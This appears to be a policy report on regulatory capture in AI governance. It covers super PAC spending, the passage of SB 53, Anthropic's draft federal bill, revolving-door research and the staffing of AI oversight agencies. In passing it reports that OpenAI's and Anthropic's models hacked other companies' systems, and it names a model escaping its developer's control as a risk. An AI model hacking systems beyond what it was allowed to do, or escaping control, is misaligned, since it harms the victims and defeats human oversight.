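Much of the advertising funded by AI super PACs has little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having fought Trump's MAGA movement, and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters learn almost nothing about AI policy from this, though legislators may learn a good deal from seeing what happened to Bores. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that when Andreessen and Horowitz's investment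 firm announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such a threat can affect a legislator's vote even if the firm spends nothing in that legislator's district.

There is less evidence that the money worked in the general election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, while its network reported $34 million in hand. Only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters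 in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Donations also tend to go to politicians who already agree with the donor. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future supported Representative Jay Obernolte in his primary. He later published a draft federal bill that would suspend some state AI laws, but the committee said it was backing a legislator who had already shown leadership on AI. The money may have helped keep him in Congress without changing anything he wrote.

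### A California bill as proposed and as passed

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He then convened a working group of academics and industry experts, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said the group's advice had shaped his later bill, SB 53, which is less punitive and is now law.

Companies disagreed about SB 53, California's new AI safety bill. *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that OpenAI warned legislators they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that many Californians blame for blocking housing. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement, Anthropic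 said it would prefer federal rules, but that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that the bill would formalise what it and other developers were already doing, and that without such a law, competition might push companies to disclose less.

Anthropic publicly supported California's AI safety bill, SB 53, after legislators had removed a provision that would have let outsiders check the company's claims. *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* notes that the provision, dropped earlier that month, would have required large developers to undergo third-party audits. The law as passed requires them only to describe how they use outside evaluators.

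This looks like corrosive capture, but the evidence is incomplete. The audit requirement changed in the way much of the industry wanted, but the timing does not show who asked for the change. Legislators also had their own reason to cut the bill back, because Newsom had vetoed a stronger one. If SB 1047 was never going to become law, the realistic alternative to SB 53 was no law, which would have suited opponents of regulation better.

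### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, with companies among the participants, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues write that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. They rely on a 2025 critique by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, who urged the drafters not to undermine the AI Act.

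If the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, as its text says, making protections optional is a loss. But companies may not have caused it. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has called for deregulation, and some national governments wanted lighter rules to attract technology firms. A stronger test of companies' influence would compare what each company requested after one draft with what changed in the next, and check whether the drafters accepted industry's requests more readily than equally well-supported requests from others.

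The case that industry influenced the Act itself is better documented. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, obtained documents and concluded from them that years of company pressure had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for important products. One European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had sought a broad exemption for open-source models and had tried to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would fall under the heavier duties.

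### Anthropic's draft bill and the fight over state laws

Companies that fail to stop a state law can ask Congress to override it, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025, Congress twice considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with a substantial federal standard, and both attempts failed. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the industry groups behind these attempts, including one that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz funded. President Trump endorsed the second attempt shortly after the head of that group visited the White House.

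After these defeats, supporters of preemption had to make concessions. In June 2026 Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published a draft that would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build AI. In exchange, large developers would have to pay licensed auditors to inspect them every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both members later put their names to a related bill, the FRONTIER Act.

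Anthropic opposed federal preemption of state laws in 2025. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company lobbied members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that included preemption, which angered White House officials. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill to congressional offices.

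Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo independent evaluation. It would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Such rules are the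 main contents of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft bill to varying degrees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than any other frontier developer had offered, but he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write further rules. Nathan Calvin thought that passing it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. He noted that Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Bores noted that Anthropic had said in its June framework that Congress should override state laws only with measures at least as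 strong as those it proposed there, and argued that this bill fell short.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within two days. Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language for a few offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He said the danger threshold came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the shutdown power without setting the bar so high that the government could never use it. He also pointed to additions since the summer's incidents, including a power for courts to halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), a Russian news article,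 reports that he conceded the wording on preemption had not been precise enough. It also reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the draft's definition of a frontier model would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

Cimino's defence of the threshold is weaker than it sounds, because California and Anthropic's draft use similar numbers for different purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk determines what developers must plan for and report, while Anthropic's draft would use its definition to decide when the government may intervene. A high threshold does more harm in a law that lets the government shut models down, because it leaves a model that might kill 40 people on the market rather than just leaving some reports unfiled.

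The high bar also has a more respectable explanation, since the export controls of June 2026 had kept Anthropic's most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks. Bullock observed that shutdown and rulemaking powers are the ones a president hostile to a particular company could most easily abuse. Requiring a court order would protect the political independence of AI regulation as well as Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to halt a model first, and the company should then be able to challenge the order quickly in court. That seems better when the danger could be irreversible, although the company would bear the losses from a mistaken order until a judge ruled.

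None of this is regulatory capture yet, because no law has resulted. So far, events have moved the other way. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

### Telling useful input from capture

Governments would write worse rules if they refused to listen to developers, who know how long a test takes and which safeguards fail. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable. Their interviewees differed on why a company might ask for regulation. One thought that some firms sincerely put public health and safety first, while another suspected that large firms support rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular. Ball says that in recent decades technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors.

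A developer's motives are hard to establish, so it is more practical to examine what it tells officials. If a developer says that a proposed safety test would take six weeks, officials can ask a rival or have their own staff try it. If the developer says that the test would hand world leadership to China, nobody can check the claim before the vote, so it deserves less weight whoever makes it.

Both kinds of input can appear in the same part of a bill, as they did in Anthropic's draft. Bullock thought its provisions on auditors' access to information improved on those in the FRONTIER Act, as one would expect from a company that works with evaluators. But the draft did not require auditors to hold a government licence, and it let developers choose and pay them. Bullock warned that auditors would then compete to be the cheapest and least bothersome. A legislator could accept the provisions on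 access and reject the approach to licensing, choosing and paying auditors without deciding whether Anthropic meant well.

Consistency is another useful sign. A company's public support for regulation is more credible when it has accepted harm to its own interests for it, as Anthropic did when it annoyed the White House in 2025. Anthropic's October draft counts against its consistency, because critics could plausibly say the draft did not meet the condition for preemption that the company had already set publicly.

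Outsiders can make this comparison only if they see the private text. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb industry influence, and one expected that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. But a record of a meeting reveals much less than the wording a company proposed there. Another interviewee thought the stage before a proposal exists might matter most, because the law takes shape then, and wanted groups outside industry to have access by then. Consulting more people takes time, which is a drawback when the technology changes every few months, but it need not take long. Critics found the main weaknesses in Anthropic's draft within a weekend of seeing it.

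## Hiring between AI companies and government

People move in both directions between government and the companies it oversees. Lobbying and campaign spending leave public records, but the influence of a job offer is harder to trace because an official may act in the hope of an offer that nobody has made. Research on other industries has found that this revolving door sometimes makes officials lenient, as its critics usually assume, but also that some officials who left for the private sector had been stricter than their colleagues.

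### Four effects of job moves

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it. If this is common, officials should treat their later employers better than they treat other companies, and the difference should be largest when those employers are hiring. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. A job needs no such agreement, because both sides can rely on industry custom and on what happened to earlier officials. It also costs the company little and avoids most of the waste in Laffont and Tirole's model, because the official fills a post that the company needed to fill anyway.

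The hope of a job in industry can also make an official stricter. Employers that want expertise look for people who have shown it, and an official can show more by fighting a hard case than by settling quickly. If so, officials who leave for industry should have been tougher in office than those who stay. They may also have favoured complicated rules, because employers pay more for staff who understand them.

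Former officials can also sell their contacts, which requires no misconduct while they are in government. Income earned this way depends on who is still there, so they lose some of it when a powerful acquaintance leaves.

People who move from industry into government can bring expertise. If that is the main effect of hiring them, we would expect them to do the job at least as well as their colleagues and not to favour their former employers. But they may also bring the industry's assumptions, a risk known as cultural capture.

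### Patent examiners who went easy on future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and used lists of licensed patent practitioners to find which law firms examiners later joined. These firms file applications for inventors, and their names appear beside the examiner's on the cover sheet of the office's letters. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialised unit, so examiners could not help a favoured firm by picking its easiest cases.

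Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. The result held when the researchers compared decisions by the same examiner and allowed for how successful each firm usually was. Grant rates were also 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the eventual employer's postcode, which might have hired the examiner but did not.

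Two further tests make it less likely that examiners simply liked certain firms, and so both approved their applications and went to work for them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and there is no obvious reason for an examiner's personal tastes to follow the job market. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

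The leniency seems to have led examiners to grant weaker patents. Patents they granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations in later patents, a common measure of quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that these results do not imply explicit agreements, since tacit understandings would produce the same pattern.

### Lawyers and bank regulators who were not lenient

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They followed 336 of its trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged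 the chief executive personally.

Lawyers who left for private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, and otherwise did about as well as other lawyers. The difference was clearest among those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a firm with a middling number of such cases, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

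Perhaps the most able lawyers both won more and received better offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and argued that if ability fully explained the pattern, lawyers who left for other firms should also have had strong results. This supports their view, though specialist firms may be better at spotting talent. The distinction matters little to the public, because under either explanation the lawyers who left had not been lenient.

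However, some measures showed weaker enforcement by lawyers who worked near senior SEC officials in Washington or who later joined specialist firms with many former SEC staff. Contacts presumably mattered more in those jobs. The study also covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favour. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

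*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online career histories of people who had worked for US federal or state banking agencies. Recruitment into the agencies and departures from them both rose in states and years with more severe enforcement actions. The rise in departures is evidence against the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs, because in that case fewer should have moved to banks when enforcement was strict.

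Lucca and colleagues read this as support for "regulatory schooling", in which people learn the rules in government and then sell that knowledge. They acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. A bank under a severe order needs staff who understand the order, so it might hire more former regulators even if some of them had been lenient. Aggregate flows cannot show how an individual official treated a particular bank. Lucca and colleagues considered a study by Shive and Forster a promising step towards answering that question.

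Their figures do show a problem keeping staff. Of those who started in banking regulation in 1988, about 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner.

### Lobbyists who lost their senator

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found a way to separate the value of contacts from the value of skill. They studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists, and looked at how each lobbyist's revenue changed when the politician they had worked for left Congress. The departure removed an important contact but didn't change the lobbyist's experience or knowledge of government.

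When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24 percent of their revenue on average, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. The drop was immediate and lasting, and revenue had not been declining beforehand. Losses were largest for lobbyists whose former employers had sat on powerful committees, such as those for tax and spending. The study detected no loss for lobbyists whose former employers had sat on none of these committees.

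This is strong evidence that clients pay for access, though it does not show that access changed any law. Clients may overestimate what a lobbyist's former boss will do for them.

There is much less evidence on recruits from industry. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. This is weak evidence against the concern that such recruits are lenient, but it does not suggest they were better.

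### Why the results differ

Patent examiners and SEC lawyers both left for law firms, but those firms had different interests. A patent firm benefits directly from lenient examiners because it wants its applications to succeed. A firm that defends companies against the SEC doesn't pay its clients' penalties and gets more business when enforcement is tough, so it can value an SEC lawyer who has just won a case against one of its clients.

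Outsiders can also see more of a trial lawyer's work than of a patent examiner's. A trial lawyer faces opponents in court who notice both skill and weakness. A patent examiner makes many small decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's review of these as mostly a rubber stamp, and few people will ever read the file of a patent that should have been refused.

Government testers of frontier AI, like patent examiners, may later work for a company that their harsh findings hurt. That could encourage leniency, but developers also need people who can break their models, so a tester who finds a serious flaw shows a skill they will pay for, especially if the agency credits the tester. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on the task. Deciding whether a flaw is serious enough to delay a launch, or how to word the public summary, shows much less skill and offers more room for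 a favour. Managers usually make those decisions, so the risk of leniency is likely to be greatest among senior staff.

### From AI companies into government

Several leading government testers came from the developers. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, and helped develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. According to NIST, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models for capabilities that matter to national security. He gave up a seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic when he joined the government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

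Geoffrey Irving joined UK AISI from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office recruited Simon Möller from Google for its safety unit. These recruits know how developers train and test their models, so they know which questions to ask. UK AISI found flaws in GPT-5.6, a model from Leung's former employer, which suggests that hiring from developers doesn't necessarily make an agency reluctant to criticise them, though outsiders can't tell whether it understated other flaws.

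Recruits from industry also set policy, where no test can check their judgement. *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that President Trump has appointed industry insiders to key posts. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked other companies. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, also blamed Trump's ties to the industry for the government's weak response. Neither produced evidence that a particular appointee had blocked a particular measure. Tech companies and their executives had also given more than $300 million to support Trump's re-election and an allied political committee. The effects of the appointments, the donations and Trump's own preference for light regulation are hard to separate.

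The Biden administration faced a similar complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a senior White House technology adviser in 2021 and 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and those staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The public should have known about this connection at the time. But the staff may have held those views before they met anyone from Anthropic, and a company's support for a policy does not make the policy bad.

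### From government to AI companies

Few of the former officials hired by AI companies ever had any power over a developer, but critics often count them all together. The table shows some of the best-known moves to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Person | Earlier public role | Role at the company | Oversaw developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic | Yes |
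| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the same institute, then adviser at CAISI | Board member, OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI policy | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | No, but helped to write policy |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Co-leader of a study that informed California's SB 53 | Chief global affairs officer, Anthropic | No, but helped to shape a law |
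| Ann O'Leary | Chief of staff to California's governor | Vice president of global policy, OpenAI | No |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Board member, Anthropic | No |

Kelly's is the clearest case of an official joining a company she had overseen. As director, she reached the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She left in February 2025, after the change of president, and Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her present post at Anthropic. No public evidence suggests that she favoured Anthropic, and she had also reached an agreement with its main rival, OpenAI. But the statistical tests that could reveal favouritism need hundreds of comparable decisions, like those made at the patent office, and the institute signed only two agreements.

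Christiano's case is stranger because he did not leave the government. He was still a senior technical adviser at CAISI when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026, and he kept both roles. The foundation said he would recuse himself from all government matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He also sits on its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. His role is therefore to oversee the company rather than lobby for it, and his expertise could do a lot of good there.

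Christiano's seat on the OpenAI foundation's board still creates problems that recusal cannot fix. CAISI can no longer use him for model evaluations, the work the government hired him to do. His work there may also have exposed him to confidential information about rival developers' models. Even if he never discusses it with OpenAI, he will still know it when he judges OpenAI's safety plans. The pool of people in this field is also small. Christiano launched the evaluation group that became METR, and Financial News reports that, a month before he joined the board, METR published the first independent findings on OpenAI's hacking of Hugging Face.

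Ball was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). He had already argued against a central AI regulator in 2025, so his case shows how hard it is to infer motives from a job change. OpenAI may have hired him because it agreed with his views. Such a hire would reward his views without changing them, though ambitious officials may notice which views companies reward.

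Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, joined Anthropic's oversight trust in January 2026 and became an executive at the company in August, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, adds to the company's legal obligations, so it is hard to see how the study favoured Anthropic, unless it would otherwise have recommended something stricter. Rules for departing officials would probably not cover cases like his, because governments often take advice from experts who hold no government job.

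Some hires seem aimed more at gaining contacts or political goodwill. O'Leary had spent more than four years at a law firm before OpenAI hired her, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026), but her former boss, Gavin Newsom, was still governor. If the lobbying study applies to her, her contacts will be less valuable once he leaves office. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, Liddell joined Anthropic's board after the company and the White House had quarreled publicly over regulation. Two people told The Information that Anthropic had earlier annoyed Trump officials by hiring several former Biden staff. If an administration treats a company's hires as signs of loyalty, the company has a reason to recruit from the president's party, which helps neither kind of independence.

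Anthropic has also recruited in Britain. Financial News reports that the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government set up UK AISI, advises the company. Matt Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026 after stepping down as chair of a government research agency.

*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the US campaign group Revolving Door Project, has the largest count, listing 98 former senior officials who had gone to the AI industry by early August. It defines the industry broadly, including chip makers, defence firms, consultancies, lobbying groups and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. The count therefore shows that AI businesses want people with government experience, but not how many of those people had overseen a frontier developer. It also omits former officials who went elsewhere, so it can't show whether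 AI companies hire more of them than other industries do. The project argues that the officials had other job options and that their decision to help AI companies gain political power is revealing. It accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some of them out of government.

### Rules on leaving, recusal and shares

Governments use four main safeguards. Cooling-off periods make officials wait before taking certain jobs or making certain contacts after they leave. Recusal keeps officials away from decisions in which they have a personal stake. Limits on shareholdings remove some of those stakes, and rules on secondments control who can work in government while still employed by another organisation. The main US rules are in federal conflict-of-interest law and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Britain relies on its Business Appointment Rules and Civil Service Management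 Code, and the EU on its Staff Regulations.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off | Senior officials may not lobby their former agency for one year | Senior officials need approval for new jobs for up to two years, and the most senior normally may not lobby government in that time | Staff must report new jobs for two years, and the institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. Senior officials normally may not lobby it for a year on matters they handled |
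| Recusal | It is a crime to work on a particular matter that affects one's own finances, or those of an organisation one directs or is negotiating a job with, without a waiver or exemption | Officials must declare conflicts and follow their department's instructions | Staff must report a personal interest that could impair their independence and normally hand the matter over |
| Shares | The same crime applies, with an exemption for small holdings in listed companies | Officials must declare relevant shares, and the department can tell them to sell | Staff may not hold stakes in companies under the institution's authority that are large enough to impair their independence |
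| Secondments | The main scheme admits staff from universities and some nonprofits, but not from companies | Departments can borrow staff from companies | The Commission borrows experts mainly from national governments |

US law restricts officials' current conflicts of interest more tightly than their future jobs. Christiano could not legally work on a matter affecting the OpenAI Foundation's finances without a waiver, so his recusal from OpenAI matters is close to the minimum the law requires. His recusal from all model evaluations probably goes further. But the US cooling-off rule restricts whom former officials may contact, not where they may work. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a large law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for a year. The Project On Government Oversight pointed out that he could still give the firm's clients "behind-the-scenes" advice.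 A senior CAISI official could likewise join a developer immediately after leaving and explain to its staff how CAISI tests models.

The EU's rules are formally stronger because the Commission can forbid a former official from taking a job. Britain can ask a former official to wait, but its rules have no statutory force. All three systems are strictest with senior officials. That suits lobbying restrictions, since senior officials have the best contacts, but it is less suited to protecting secrets. A junior tester who has spent a month with an unreleased model may know more of value to a rival company than the agency's director does.

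Disclosure is less burdensome than any of these restrictions. Former SEC staff must file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. According to Chicago Booth, the Project On Government Oversight counted 789 of these notices in five years, some filed by people who had left only days earlier. Outsiders could use the notices to identify cases worth investigating, though the notices did not prove that anyone had done a favour. AI agencies could publish similar notices with little effort, and could extend them to cover behind-the-scenes advice.

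### What a longer wait would cost

A longer cooling-off period makes a future job in industry less valuable to officials, so they are less tempted to earn it with a favour. It also makes government jobs less attractive to honest people who expect to return to industry.

Suppose a developer would pay a former tester $200,000 a year more than any other employer, but only for the first five years after the tester leaves government, because the tester's knowledge would then be out of date. Softening one report would raise the tester's chance of getting the job by 20 percentage points. The tester would want at least $100,000 to accept the risk of exposure and a bad conscience. If the tester can take the job immediately, softening the report is worth 20 percent of $1 million, or $200,000, so the tester does it. Each year the tester has to wait before taking the job reduces the total extra pay by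 $200,000, and so reduces the expected gain from softening the report by $40,000.

Suppose ten honest experts are thinking of joining the agency, and each is sure of such a job afterwards. The least committed would give up $100,000 of later earnings to serve, the next $200,000, and so on up to $1 million.

| Length of wait | Value of the favour | Does the tester soften the report? | Cost to an honest expert | Experts who still join |
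|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | Yes | $0 | 10 |
| 1 year | $160,000 | Yes | $200,000 | 9 |
| 2 years | $120,000 | Yes | $400,000 | 7 |
| 3 years | $80,000 | No | $600,000 | 5 |

In this example, the agency loses three experts before the rule prevents any favours, and five by the time it works. The wait is poorly targeted because an honest expert loses all the extra pay, while the tempted tester loses only the fifth that depends on the favour. Cooling-off periods could work better with real figures. For instance, if one softened report made the job almost certain, a wait would reduce the value of the favour much faster.

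The agency has two other ways to stop the favour. It could have a second tester repeat the work and keep a record of every change to a report, so that testers treat the risk of exposure as a loss of $250,000 instead of $100,000. The favour would then be worth less than the risk even without a wait, and all ten experts would join. Or the agency could impose the three-year wait and pay every departing tester the $200,000 a year they would lose. Honest experts would lose nothing, and the favour would still be worth only $80,000, because testers would receive the payment whether or not they did the favour. This would cost $600,000 per departure, which is a lot for a small agency but not much compared with what a developer might gain from an early launch.

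### A controlled exchange or a ban

Supporters of a ban have a serious case. Officials can favour a firm in the hope of a job without any agreement, so the usual defences against corruption will not detect it. The patent study shows that officials can go easy even on firms that never hire them, so recusal from one named company may be too narrow. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an official with a specialised skill can guess their likely employers years in advance. A ban would also spare honest officials the suspicion that now follows every move.

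Objections to restricting the revolving door are mostly about the quality of the staff agencies would be left with. De Chiara and Schwarz accept that closing the revolving door can solve the problem of capture, but warn that it can create other inefficiencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the strongest evidence of leniency, caution that their results do not by themselves justify restrictions on later jobs. Such restrictions could keep talented people out of the patent office, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. Without a revolving door, the SEC might also have lost some of its toughest lawyers. A ban on recruiting from industry would be worse, because it would have kept Christiano, Irving and Leung out of the agencies that most needed them.

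A ban on former officials joining developers would also be easy to get around, because they could work for a developer's law firm, an investor or a consultancy and give much the same advice. A ban wide enough to cover all of these would rule out most of the jobs an AI expert is qualified for.

On balance, the evidence supports letting people move between AI companies and government under rules that depend on what each official decides. Staff who search for flaws could move fairly freely if a second person checks their work. The few who decide what to publish, or whether to act against a company, should have a longer paid waiting period before taking a company job. Every official should have to report job talks when they begin and drop any work that affects the prospective employer.

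Confidential information justifies a firmer rule. A developer may hesitate to give CAISI an unreleased model if the person testing it could join a rival before its release. Anyone with such access should have to wait until the model is public before joining a competitor. For most models, the wait would probably be months rather than years, short enough that few recruits would turn down the job over it.

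## Technical staff: what oversight requires and what agencies have

Long cooling-off periods deter technical experts from joining agencies, which does more harm because agencies already struggle to fill technical posts. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit for the most advanced models had 36 staff in late July, days before it gained the power to investigate OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Whether that is too few depends on what the staff have to do.

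### Five kinds of technical work

Overseeing a frontier model involves at least five technical tasks, and few people are good at all of them.

| Task | Skills | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Knowledge of the danger itself, such as microbiology or hacking, and experience in measuring what models can do | Little, for trial runs |
| Running tests | Software engineering, and skill at getting a model's best performance | A lot, if the tasks are long or the agency has to host the model |
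| Reading a safety case | Statistics, machine learning and enough experience to notice missing evidence | Little, unless staff repeat the company's tests |
| Investigating incidents | Computer forensics and knowledge of how AI agents operate | Moderate, to search logs and reproduce the failure |
| Writing standards | Broad technical judgement, drafting and negotiation | Almost none |

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a developer reports in its safety case that a model failed all 50 attempts at a dangerous cyberattack. A model that succeeds once in every 100 attempts would have about a 60 percent chance of failing 50 times in a row, so the result is weak evidence of safety. A trained reader would ask for 300 attempts, because such a model would then have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

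If each attempt uses $100 of computing, repeating the test properly, with 300 attempts, costs $30,000. A set of 50 such tasks costs $1.5 million, or 15 percent of the $10 million a year that Congress gives CAISI. The agency can avoid part of this cost when the developer runs the model and provides free access. But to test a downloadable model privately, the agency has to host it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

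The mix of skills matters as much as the headcount. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most staff in its AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Such a team is well suited to investigating how a model broke into another company's systems, but it would probably need outside help to judge whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

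### What each agency has

The three main agencies publish different figures at different times, so the table compares them only roughly.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Probably about 80 or fewer (mid-2026, inferred) | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (mid-2026) |
| Staff on frontier models | No published figure | About 90 technical staff (August 2025) | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit (mid-2026 to September 2026) |
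| Budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan (fiscal 2026) | About $80 million to $90 million a year (2026, inferred) | €46.5 million (autumn 2025, period unclear) |
| Pay | Well below the private sector (July 2026) | Above normal civil service rates (autumn 2025) | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax (autumn 2025) |
| Vacancies | No permanent head (November 2026) | Interim director appointed in September 2025 | About 40 more posts expected in 2027 (August 2026) |

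The EU figures conflict mainly because they describe different groups. The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on a Politico report, put the safety unit, A3, at 37 people, one more than Stan's figure. The Commission had given a count of more than 40 some weeks earlier, and The New York Times put it at about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Departures, new arrivals or how temporary staff were counted could explain such a small gap.

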